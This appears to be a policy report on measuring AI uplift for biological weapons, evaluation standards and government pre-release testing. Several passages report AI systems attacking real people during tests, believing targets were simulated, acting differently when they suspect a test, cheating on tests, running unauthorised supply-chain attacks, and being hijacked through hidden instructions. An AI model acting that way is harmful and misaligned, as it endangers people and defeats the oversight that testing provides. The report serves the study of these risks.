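Measured uplift depends on the task tested. A weapon can be made in many ways, and a trial usually covers one, so finding no uplift with that method doesn't rule it out for others. The result also depends on whether testers score single steps or the whole project. Suppose a project has five independent steps, and a model raises the success rate on each from 50% to 70%. Success on each step is then 1.4 times as likely, but the chance of completing all five rises from about 3% to 17%, a more than fivefold increase.

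Developers update models without notice. One interviewee found that a model had begun to refuse more requests while the team was still preparing its experiment. If that happens halfway through a trial, early and late participants will have used different versions of the model. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study.

### Two studies of novices in biology

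The largest public trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found little effect. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, had internet access only. The rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

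Hong and colleagues preregistered their main measure, the completion of three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus). Four of 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times.

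The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is good evidence against a very large effect, but poor evidence that there was none.

Other measures favoured the group with models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance overall. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less reliable because people who drop out may differ between the groups. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the whole project, a larger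 share of the model group reached the step.

After the main result, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any improvement at 85.5%. The best reading of the trial as a whole is that AI helped modestly.

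The participants' habits may explain why the benefit was not larger. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Models often gave wrong sequences and reagents in the DNA task, which novices would have had trouble noticing. Four in ten participants with models never uploaded a picture to one. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to find them less helpful, while those without came to think that models would have helped more.

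A study of computer-based tasks found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to more than 17% with several LLMs.

The paper's summary describes novices with models as "4.16× more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio. The simple ratio of 17% to 5% is about 3.4, and the 4.16 is a different quantity from the 1.42 in the laboratory trial. If accuracy without models stays at 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of between 12% and 27% with models, or roughly 2.4 to 5.3 times the accuracy without them.

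The design was also weaker than that of the laboratory trial. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did most kinds of task, alternating in a fixed order between working with models and without them. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks and long exercises, usually one each, and the researchers assigned them at random. Some participants already had experience in testing models or writing prompts. The effect was large, though, and appeared in seven of the eight sets. The exception was a virology exercise for which everyone received the key scientific paper. People scored 58% without models and 53% with them, so much of the models' value there may have come from finding the right source.

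Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so this doesn't mean the novices had become experts.

The two studies are compatible. Answering a question about a procedure is easier than carrying it out, and models have improved faster at answering. Both studies used models from 2025, which developers have since replaced with far more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case even for its time, because users with more practice or better software around the models might have achieved more.

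### "Meaningful" and "significant" uplift

Company thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful", which is how OpenAI describes the help a model must be able to give to reach its High level. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. The results of their trial could support opposite decisions, depending on how much uplift someone considers meaningful.

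| If "meaningful" meant | Typical laboratory task (Hong and colleagues) | Computer tasks (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Any improvement | Probable, but not established | Yes |
| At least 2 times | Unlikely, but possible | Yes |
| At least 3 times | Almost certainly not | Probably |

"Meaningful" uplift could plausibly mean doubling the chance of success, and the laboratory trial neither proves nor rules out an effect that large. A developer therefore needs a rule for uncertain results as well as a numerical threshold. The model in this trial would need safeguards if the rule requires them unless a doubling is ruled out, but not if it requires them only once a doubling is proven.

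"Significant" is worse, because it has a technical meaning that depends on the size of the trial. A rise from 10% to 25% isn't statistically significant with 40 people in each group, but it is with 200. With 20,000, even a rise from 10% to 11% would be. A company that tested too few people to detect uplift could truthfully report "no significant uplift".

Another gap, according to Kelly and colleagues, is that many thresholds refer to increasing what people can do without specifying whether those people already have AI. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is an exception because it uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

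A usable threshold might be that the model raises the share of science graduates who complete a specified task within a week by at least 10 percentage points, compared with internet search without AI. The company would assume that the model meets this threshold unless the whole 95% interval for the increase is below 10 points. Companies have reasons to avoid such precise wording, because nobody knows how a 10-point rise in a laboratory would change the number of real attacks, and the task would soon be out of date. But if no number is set in advance, a company can later choose one that lets it release the model.

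### Costs and ethical limits

Participants in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions. Together they spent about 22,600 hours, more than 11 years of full-time work. The organisers paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and had to provide a secure laboratory, reagents and safety training. The last session was in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. During the trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and participants were given access to both.

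A developer can't repeat this for every release. Before Zhang and colleagues' work, human trials of weapons-related skills often had only eight to ten participants. Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision in 2025 to apply stronger protections to Claude Opus 4. That was a defensible use of limited evidence because the company erred on the side of caution. A trial of ten people would be a much worse basis for declaring a model safe. If 10% of people would succeed without the model and 25% with it, nobody in the model group would succeed in about a quarter of trials with five people per group.

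Ethics also limits how realistic a trial can be. No review board would let researchers ask students to make a dangerous pathogen, and a realistic enough trial would teach its participants the skill that worries officials. Hong and colleagues therefore used a harmless virus, split the work into separate tasks, and left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory. A real attacker would have to do both, and a model might help with them more or less than with the tasks in the trial.

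Publishing a detailed report is also risky because it could reveal which steps stop most people and which model gets them past those steps. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed that risk for the laboratory trial before authorising publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had one seat on the board, though funders had no authority over the trial's design.

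Because of security or commercial concerns, researchers didn't expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed. Company reports often leave out basic facts, such as whether participants had a day or a week. The interviewees suggest tiered access, in which officials and vetted researchers see the full method and the public sees a summary. This would help a government check a company's claim of low uplift, but outsiders would still have to trust the government's account.

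### Cheaper proxies

The usual substitute is to test the model without people. A developer can run a set of virology questions on a new model in hours, repeat it after every update and compare the scores directly. Human trials are slower to repeat and harder to compare because each new model needs new participants.

Another argument for these tests is that they better reflect what a skilled attacker could get from a model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% alone, while assisted novices scored 25%. The novices weren't using all of the models' ability, and a determined attacker might use more of it. On this view, the model's own score is an estimate of the danger once people have learned to use it well.

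The laboratory trial shows the weakness of that argument. Hong and colleagues chose models that scored highly on biology tests, some of them higher than experts, yet those models made little difference to how many novices finished the core tasks. A question set can't measure whether someone keeps cells free of contamination or notices that an answer is wrong. A model's score may also not be a reliable upper limit on how well novices perform with AI help. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, assisted novices scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. However, some participants had found questions from that set online, so assisted novices may not really have outperformed the model.

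Paskov and colleagues' interviewees would also use AI agents as simulated participants to find flaws in a trial before paying people to take part, but not to replace the people. An agent that imitates a novice may know more biology than a real novice, and it can't do the physical lab work.

Proxies are most useful for deciding which models need a human trial, much as Microsoft uses general tests to decide which models to examine for dangerous abilities. If a model scores highly and there is no time for a trial, it is safer to assume that the model gives substantial uplift, though this means restricting some models that would have helped an attacker very little.

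## How official guidance says models should be tested

Most official advice on testing covers the cheaper, automated kind, in which a model answers questions or attempts tasks and software marks the results. The US institute released draft guidance on these tests, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed in July with *Best Practice*, a guide to automated evaluation. Both are meant to ensure that a score from one laboratory means the same as a score from another.

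To standardise an evaluation, testers have to fix five things:

1. The objective, or why they are running the test. They may want to compare two models, or to find out whether one of them needs stronger safeguards.
2. The thing they are measuring, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The Network calls this the measurement construct.
3. The protocol, which covers the questions, the wording of the prompts, the tools the model can use and the number of attempts it gets.
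4. The scoring, including who or what marks the answers.
5. The report, which should let someone else repeat the test.

Two laboratories that use the same questions can still get different scores if they differ on the protocol or the scoring.

### What the two documents cover

NIST wrote its draft for technical staff at developers, companies that deploy models and outside evaluators. It took comments until 31 March 2026, and the Network was still citing the draft in July. The Network wrote its guide only for outside evaluators and assumes they will use tests that others have built. The guide follows the same sequence as NIST's draft and refers readers to that draft for detail.

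The Network's guide leaves out:

- tests of safeguards, in which a red team tries to get past a model's refusals;
- tests of agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out long tasks on their own;
- tests of a model's tendencies, or how likely it is to behave in a certain way;
- assessments that only a specialist can mark;
- human uplift studies, for which it points to RAND's advice;
- the interpretation of results.

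The guide leaves out most of what worries officials. A tester who followed it could measure how much a model knows about viruses, but would need other advice to find out whether its safeguards work, whether it deceives its operators, or what score should count as dangerous. NIST's draft also covers agents and has a part on analysing and reporting results. The Network's members intend to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

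### Choosing a test

The Network wants evaluators to define what they are measuring before they pick a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. They should then show that the benchmark measures what they defined, which is called construct validity. External validity is whether a result holds outside the test.

Suppose a developer uses multiple-choice virology questions to test whether its model would help a novice make a virus. The questions may validly measure knowledge, but the laboratory trial described in the previous section gives reason to doubt that knowledge translates into help in the laboratory. Under the Network's advice, the developer can still use the questions if it explains how they relate to practical help and limits its claims to what they cover.

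Evaluators should also check the difficulty, number and variety of the questions, and whether the model might have seen them in training. They need to know how people do on the same questions, because a score of 10% could be poor or could be better than most specialists manage.

The Network warns that automating marking pushes testers towards skills that a machine can mark. As a result, there will tend to be many results on knowledge and few on practical work. The warning applies to nearly all the tests that governments and companies run.

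NIST AI 200-2, a draft released in August, takes the opposite approach. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital buying a diagnostic system has good reason to want its own test, but results become harder to compare as each organisation fits its test more closely to its own needs.

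### Elicitation

A model's score depends heavily on how testers prompt it, and a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. The Network therefore says that testers should always mark answers the same way for every model, but should sometimes obtain those answers differently. Testers should adapt the prompt to each model if they want to find out what each can do, but keep it fixed if they want to know how well a particular prompt works across models.

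Capability elicitation is the Network's term for the work of bringing out a model's abilities after training. Testers might rewrite instructions, change the format or let the model reason for longer. The Network calls it an experimental process and recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, to see how the model behaves;
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for trying out prompts and settings;
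- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which testers don't look at until they run the final test.

The division is needed because anyone who tries many prompts and reports the best score is partly reporting luck. If a model's true success rate is 60% and 20 prompts all work equally well, chance alone moves each prompt's score on 200 questions by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction. If those errors are independent, the best of the 20 prompts will score about 66% on average, although it is no better than the others.

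Dividing the questions makes the final score less precise, though. If a benchmark has 200 questions and testers set aside 50 for the final score, the margin of error on a result of 60% doubles from about 7 percentage points to about 14. The Network concedes that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each set matters more. Many benchmarks on dangerous subjects are small because specialists have to write them, so testers often have to choose between using enough questions to elicit the model's abilities well and keeping enough to measure them precisely.

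Testers should record which settings they tried, including the ones they discarded, whether the model's safeguards were on, and which company's servers ran the model. Providers may run the same model with different memory limits or with its numbers stored less precisely, which can reduce its ability without any visible sign. The Network suggests quickly comparing the model's scores with published ones before the main test.

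All this costs money that outside evaluators may not have. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that the pace of development and soaring compute costs were straining evaluators just as models became harder to measure. The Network does not say what they should do first. A paper by France's institute, which UK AISI summarises, suggests that evaluators first identify the decision their work will inform and the result that would change it, then start with light tests that show whether a deeper one is worth the expense.

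### Terms for the same things

The Network's guide ends with a terminology section, and it shows how far the field is from a common vocabulary.

| The Network's term | Meaning | Other terms in use |
|---|---|---|
| Capability elicitation | Bringing out a model's abilities to the level the test requires | Performance optimisation (NIST) |
| Evaluation | One set of tasks that testers give to a model | Benchmark |
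| Testing run | All the evaluations of a model in one exercise | Evaluation |
| Test item | A single question or problem | Sample, example |
| LLM-as-a-judge | A language model that marks another model's answers | Autograder |

The word "evaluation" causes the most confusion. In the Network's usage, testing a model on 20 question sets, which could take an afternoon, counts as 20 evaluations. In the other common usage, each evaluation is a separate exercise with its own report. An official who reads that a company carried out "three evaluations" before a release should find out which meaning is intended.

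"Capability elicitation" and "performance optimisation" refer to the same work. To a newcomer, the first term suggests that the ability is already there, while the second could be mistaken for an attempt to improve the product. The Network adds that testers may be looking for a model's typical performance rather than its upper limit. Company safety frameworks usually call for the upper limit, because an attacker would look for it. Readers therefore learn little from a laboratory's statement that it "performed elicitation" unless it also says which level it was aiming for.

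The US institute helped found the Network, which based its guide on the institute's draft. The two bodies still use different names for one of the central steps.

### Scoring

Models can give different answers to the same question, so testers usually run each question several times. How they combine the results can affect the final score more than the model does. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt, and gets five attempts.

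| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Average across attempts | 30% |
| At least one success in five | 83% |
| At least three successes in five | 16% |

All three scores are correct. The 83% score is the relevant one for an attacker who can see whether an attack has worked and try again. The 16% score is closer to what a company needs to know before it relies on a model to defend its network. The Network asks evaluators to choose the rule that reflects what they are measuring and to report that rule with the score.

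Software can mark a multiple-choice answer exactly. For essays and plans, testers increasingly use a second language model as a judge, with a written marking scheme. The Network wants testers to compare a representative sample of the judge's marks with human marks, and suggests using several judges or marking schemes.

### Accuracy beyond the questions in the test

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two things that a percentage score can measure. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, while generalised accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have included. Officials nearly always want to know generalised accuracy, because attackers will not limit themselves to the questions in the test.

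Suppose that a model answers 60% of 200 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of a larger population, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.068

or about 7 points, so the model's generalised accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%. A rival that scores 65% isn't clearly better. If the two models answered separate samples of 200 questions, the interval for the difference between them runs from about −4.5 to 14.5 points.

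Both models usually answer the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. How much more precise depends on how many questions only one model got right, which a reader can't tell from the two percentages alone. The rival got ten more questions right overall. If it got 20 right that the first model missed, and missed 10 that the first model got right, the interval runs from about −0.3 to 10.3 points and the result is still not quite clear. If those numbers are 12 and 2, the interval runs from about 1.4 to 8.6 points and the rival is probably better.

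Asking each question many times reduces only part of the uncertainty. For example, two models could both score 60% on a 200-question benchmark, the first by always getting the same 120 questions right and the second by having a 60% chance on every question. If testers ask each question ten times, the margin of error for the second model's generalised accuracy falls from about 7 points to about 2. The first model's margin stays at about 7 because repeating the same questions adds no information about how it would do on others, although its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60%.

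Keller and colleagues propose a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and separates these two kinds of variation. They tried it on 22 language models and three widely used benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from the usual methods and had narrower margins of error, but it relies on more assumptions. In NIST's example, the language models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks. On word problems about simple tables, they tended to be consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than on others. They were less consistent on each question in the set of logic problems.

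The analysis also showed that question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Developers and officials should therefore be careful with claims that a model has passed "expert-level" questions, because the label describes how difficult the writers expected the questions to be for people, and even that expectation may be wrong.

The margins are also valid only if the questions are a representative sample of the larger set of questions that could have been asked. Most benchmark developers collect the questions they can get, so a benchmark may omit a whole area of virology, and no formula can correct for that.

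Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that even careful measurement of accuracy is not enough. It reports that, across 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, which includes consistency and resistance to small changes in wording, improved only slightly. It asks NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement and to have evaluators report the severity of failures as well as their frequency. This advice matters most for models that act on their own, since one rare failure can delete a database, and less for misuse, because an attacker can discard bad answers and ask again.

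### What a report should contain

According to the Princeton comment, NIST's draft recommends that evaluators share their methods and consider publishing results for each question alongside the total. The draft lists releasing transcripts, the full record of what a model wrote and did, as an emerging practice. The Network asks evaluators to keep complete logs and record the model version, settings and test code version.

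In February 2026 the Network published a list of points on which its members agreed, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that reports should describe each evaluation separately, explain the elicitation and state the main findings in terms that non-specialists can follow. Members and companies did not agree on how flexible a report template should be. This matters because a template that is too flexible would not make two laboratories report the same facts.

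They also left open how much evaluators should disclose. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except for material such as weapons-related questions and ways to get past safeguards. The exceptions are reasonable, but outsiders will have to take much of a bioweapons test on trust, as with uplift studies.

### The Network's joint tests

The Network has tried out common methods in three joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, in February 2025, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the members' main lesson from these early exercises, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

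The third exercise, whose results were published in July 2025, was the largest and tested agents. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the half on hacking. Every member except the United States took part. The participants kept the models anonymous because they were studying the testing methods, not the models.

In Singapore's half, two models attempted about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, a harmless request led the model to a file containing hidden instructions to steal data or money. The tools were simulated, so no one could be harmed. Two other models judged the results, and people who knew the languages checked them.

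The pass rate in English was about 40%, slightly above the other languages overall. The larger model's best result in any language was about 57%, and the smaller model's was about 35%. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the best rates had reached about 99%. UK AISI treats the fall as a possible sign that agents are harder to make safe. That caution is warranted because the pass rate mixes safety with competence. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts harmful actions as failures, but on some tasks a model also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate the tools. The small advantage for English may be chance, since each language had only about 160 tasks, which gives a margin of error of nearly 8 points on one model's score of 40%.

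The results on automated marking are clearer. One judge model disagreed with the human markers on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. For most languages, the judges were too lenient. If all of the first judge's disagreements were lenient, a true pass rate of 40% would appear as 63%. The less accurate judge's developer claimed support only for English, which may explain some of that judge's disagreement with people marking in Hindi or Korean. The participants concluded that judge models can't yet reliably replace people for this kind of work.

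In Britain's half of the testing, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australian testers ran two public sets of hacking tasks on two models. They first used the same settings to check that their set-ups agreed, and then each changed different settings. When two laboratories get different scores, the cause could be the prompt, the tools, the budget or a fault in one laboratory's software. Testers can find out which by changing one setting at a time from a shared starting point.

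| What the testers changed or found | Effect |
|---|---|
| More randomness in the model's output | One model became less accurate; the other hardly changed |
| Double the text budget per attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens | Almost no extra successes |
| A different prompt, or one tool fewer | No significant effect on overall success |
| Faults in the test environment | Present in 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed |

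The faults are the most troubling result. Suppose a model fails 60 tasks out of 100 and the environment was faulty in 40% of those. Then 24 failures are in doubt, and the model's success rate without the faults could have been between 40% and 64%. The tasks were still solvable by other routes, so the true rate was probably closer to 40%, but a regulator who saw only the score would not know it was uncertain.

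The finding about text budgets may already be out of date. The models of 2025 made poor use of extra text, but the participants warned that a low limit could hide the abilities of stronger models. The guide the Network published a year later covers little of this because it excludes agents.

The United States has influenced the Network's methods more through drafting than through these tests. It hosted the San Diego meeting that produced most of the agreed points, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes these points reflect many of the US institute's efforts.

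### The evaluation requirements in the EU Code

Developers that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice take on firmer obligations. The Network notes in its guide that Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is true of the test itself and doesn't come from a mistake in the method. Faulty environments like those in the joint exercise can destroy it.

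The appendix also requires signatories to use elicitation that is at least state of the art, to match what realistic attackers could get out of the model, and to reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. They must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

| | NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | The Network's guide | EU Code, Appendix 3 |
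|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding in practice on signatories |
| Written for | Developers, deployers and outside evaluators | Outside evaluators | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| Agents | Covered | Excluded | Covered |
| Tendencies and safeguards | Not the main focus | Excluded | Covered |
| Level of elicitation | Depends on the objective | Depends on the objective | At least state of the art |

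The European Code sets a higher standard than the American and international guidance but gives developers less help in meeting it. The Network's guide explains how to divide test questions into three sets, while the Code leaves developers to work out what "state of the art" means at any given time. The documents therefore complement each other reasonably well. A developer could cite the American or international advice to show the Commission that its question-based tests were rigorous, but it would need other guidance for its tests of agents and safeguards.

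### Saturation, cheating and test awareness

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. On ExploitBench, for example, OpenAI's Astra scored 100%. A saturated test can still identify weak models, but it can't measure how far a strong model's ability extends beyond the hardest question, which a developer needs to know near a capability threshold. Testers then have to write harder questions, and they can't directly compare the new scores with those of older models tested on the earlier version.

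High scores can also be misleading, because a model may have seen the questions in training or may cheat during the test, for instance by finding the answers or interfering with the marking. The Network recommends keeping questions private, limiting internet access and reading transcripts, using a second model to scan them when there are too many for people to read. NIST started a programme in 2026 that scores models on data withheld from their developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The programme begins with models that interpret images as well as text.

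Limiting internet access makes a test less realistic, because a real attacker would be online. UK AISI had given agents access in its hacking tests for that reason. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a few runs the agents used this access to act against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened its controls. Testers have to give up some realism to keep other people safe, and should say so when they report the score.

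A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

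That figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of runs. Anthropic tried to measure something closer to this by examining the model's internal workings during its own audits. In 43% of transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, up from 36% for an earlier model. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour. The objection is fair, because if the model became more careful in those cases, the audit made it look safer than it is, and readers cannot correct for that.

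The Network advises evaluators to report any output in which a model indicates that it may be in a test, and to discuss how this awareness might affect the result. It adds that a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet know how to measure this unstated awareness well.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises developers not to dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model believed nothing was real. It studies a UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people. In reconstructions of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Evaluators should therefore count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning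 mentions a simulation. They should give much less weight to good behaviour from a model that suspects a test, because the suspicion may be causing the good behaviour.

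## What governments do with test results

Governments send most test results privately to the developer and publish a small share. Officials also use the results to brief security agencies, advise federal buyers and track foreign competitors. Companies have fixed safeguards because of government tests and have said so publicly. No published evidence shows that a result from the American or British institute has stopped a release or determined a purchase.

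### The agreements

The US institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST attributed the changes to Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 strategy, in an announcement reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

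On 5 May 2026 the institute announced agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow officials to test models before and after public release (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) described them as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. They came about a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattack tools on its own. All five companies with agreements signed voluntarily, whereas the European Commission can now demand access.

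UK AISI has similar voluntary arrangements. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere each have a wider memorandum with the British government that includes a commitment to work with it. Google DeepMind agreed in December 2025 to share data and publish research jointly, and Microsoft reached its agreement with the institute on the same day as its American one.

### The versions that testers receive

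Developers often reduce or remove safeguards on the models they give the US institute, much as OpenAI does for its own tests. By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The count is hard to interpret because "evaluation" has more than one meaning.

Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that some of the work takes place in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, which works on AI and national security. A result can therefore reach military or intelligence staff without becoming public. These arrangements predate the classified benchmark that Trump ordered in June.

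CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses several American models for comparison and explains how the US institute configures them. To measure what the models could do, the institute tested them with their system-level safeguards off. These safeguards are separate programs, such as filters that screen requests and answers. The institute did not remove the refusals the models had learned in training, so the scores may understate what someone could do after stealing a model and removing those refusals. To measure the safeguards, the institute tested the models in the same configurations the public uses.

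A developer may also change a model after the test. OpenAI updated the safeguards on GPT-5.5 after UK AISI tested it in spring 2026, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final safeguards worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's own assurance that the update was enough.

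### Private feedback and fixes

The best-documented fixes date from 2025. That September, OpenAI reported that the US institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. An attacker who combined these flaws with a trick to hijack the agent could have taken control of the computer it was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that government testers had found a general way past its safeguards, and that it had restructured the safeguards in response. UK AISI published its own account of working with both companies on model security.

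These accounts are credible because the companies and the institutes describe the same collaboration. They probably give a flattering picture of it overall, though, because a company has much more to lose by announcing that officials advised it to delay a product than by announcing a flaw that it fixed in a day. The public record therefore likely contains more quick repairs than serious disagreements.

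Releases that a government test changed are harder to find. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than the company's earlier models. News broke the same day that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI attributed that decision to its own alignment tests, and UK AISI's finding was about a different model.

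The US government's strongest known intervention came in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to US citizens. Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5, according to the newsletter article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. A government test may have prompted the restriction, but no public evidence connects the two. If one did, it would be a much better example of testing affecting a release than any officials have published.

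### Joint tests by the United States and Britain

The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share research, staff and model access. They published two joint reports that year, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. Both reports covered biology, hacking and software development, and compared each new model with earlier ones.

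The institutes called these evaluations "pre-deployment" because they tested the models before release. But both models were already on sale when the reports came out, so outsiders could not have used the findings to argue for a delay. The reports are the last standalone assessments of American models on NIST's news list for the US institute.

The 2026 joint exercise assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had opened the model to users on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, so that anyone could download and run it. The institutes released their findings on 23 July in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

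They first ran ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. It uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choosing on the target, the most serious result. The best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

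The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Leading American models | 28.5 | 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 for the two best |

One success in ten attempts shows that the model can complete the attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The network was also an easy target because it had no defenders, the testers gave the model its first foothold, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems without help, once someone had given it access and told it to.

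Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Moonshot released the weights anyway. The institutes had no power to prevent the release, and Moonshot had little reason to hesitate because their main finding was that the model was well behind the leading American models.

Scores are also difficult to compare across publications. The joint report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, but the US institute had published a score of 21.4% six days earlier. The institutes do not explain the difference. It is small compared with the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best models, but it is about a third of the eight points that separate GLM-5.2 from Kimi K3.

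### The US institute's assessments of Chinese models

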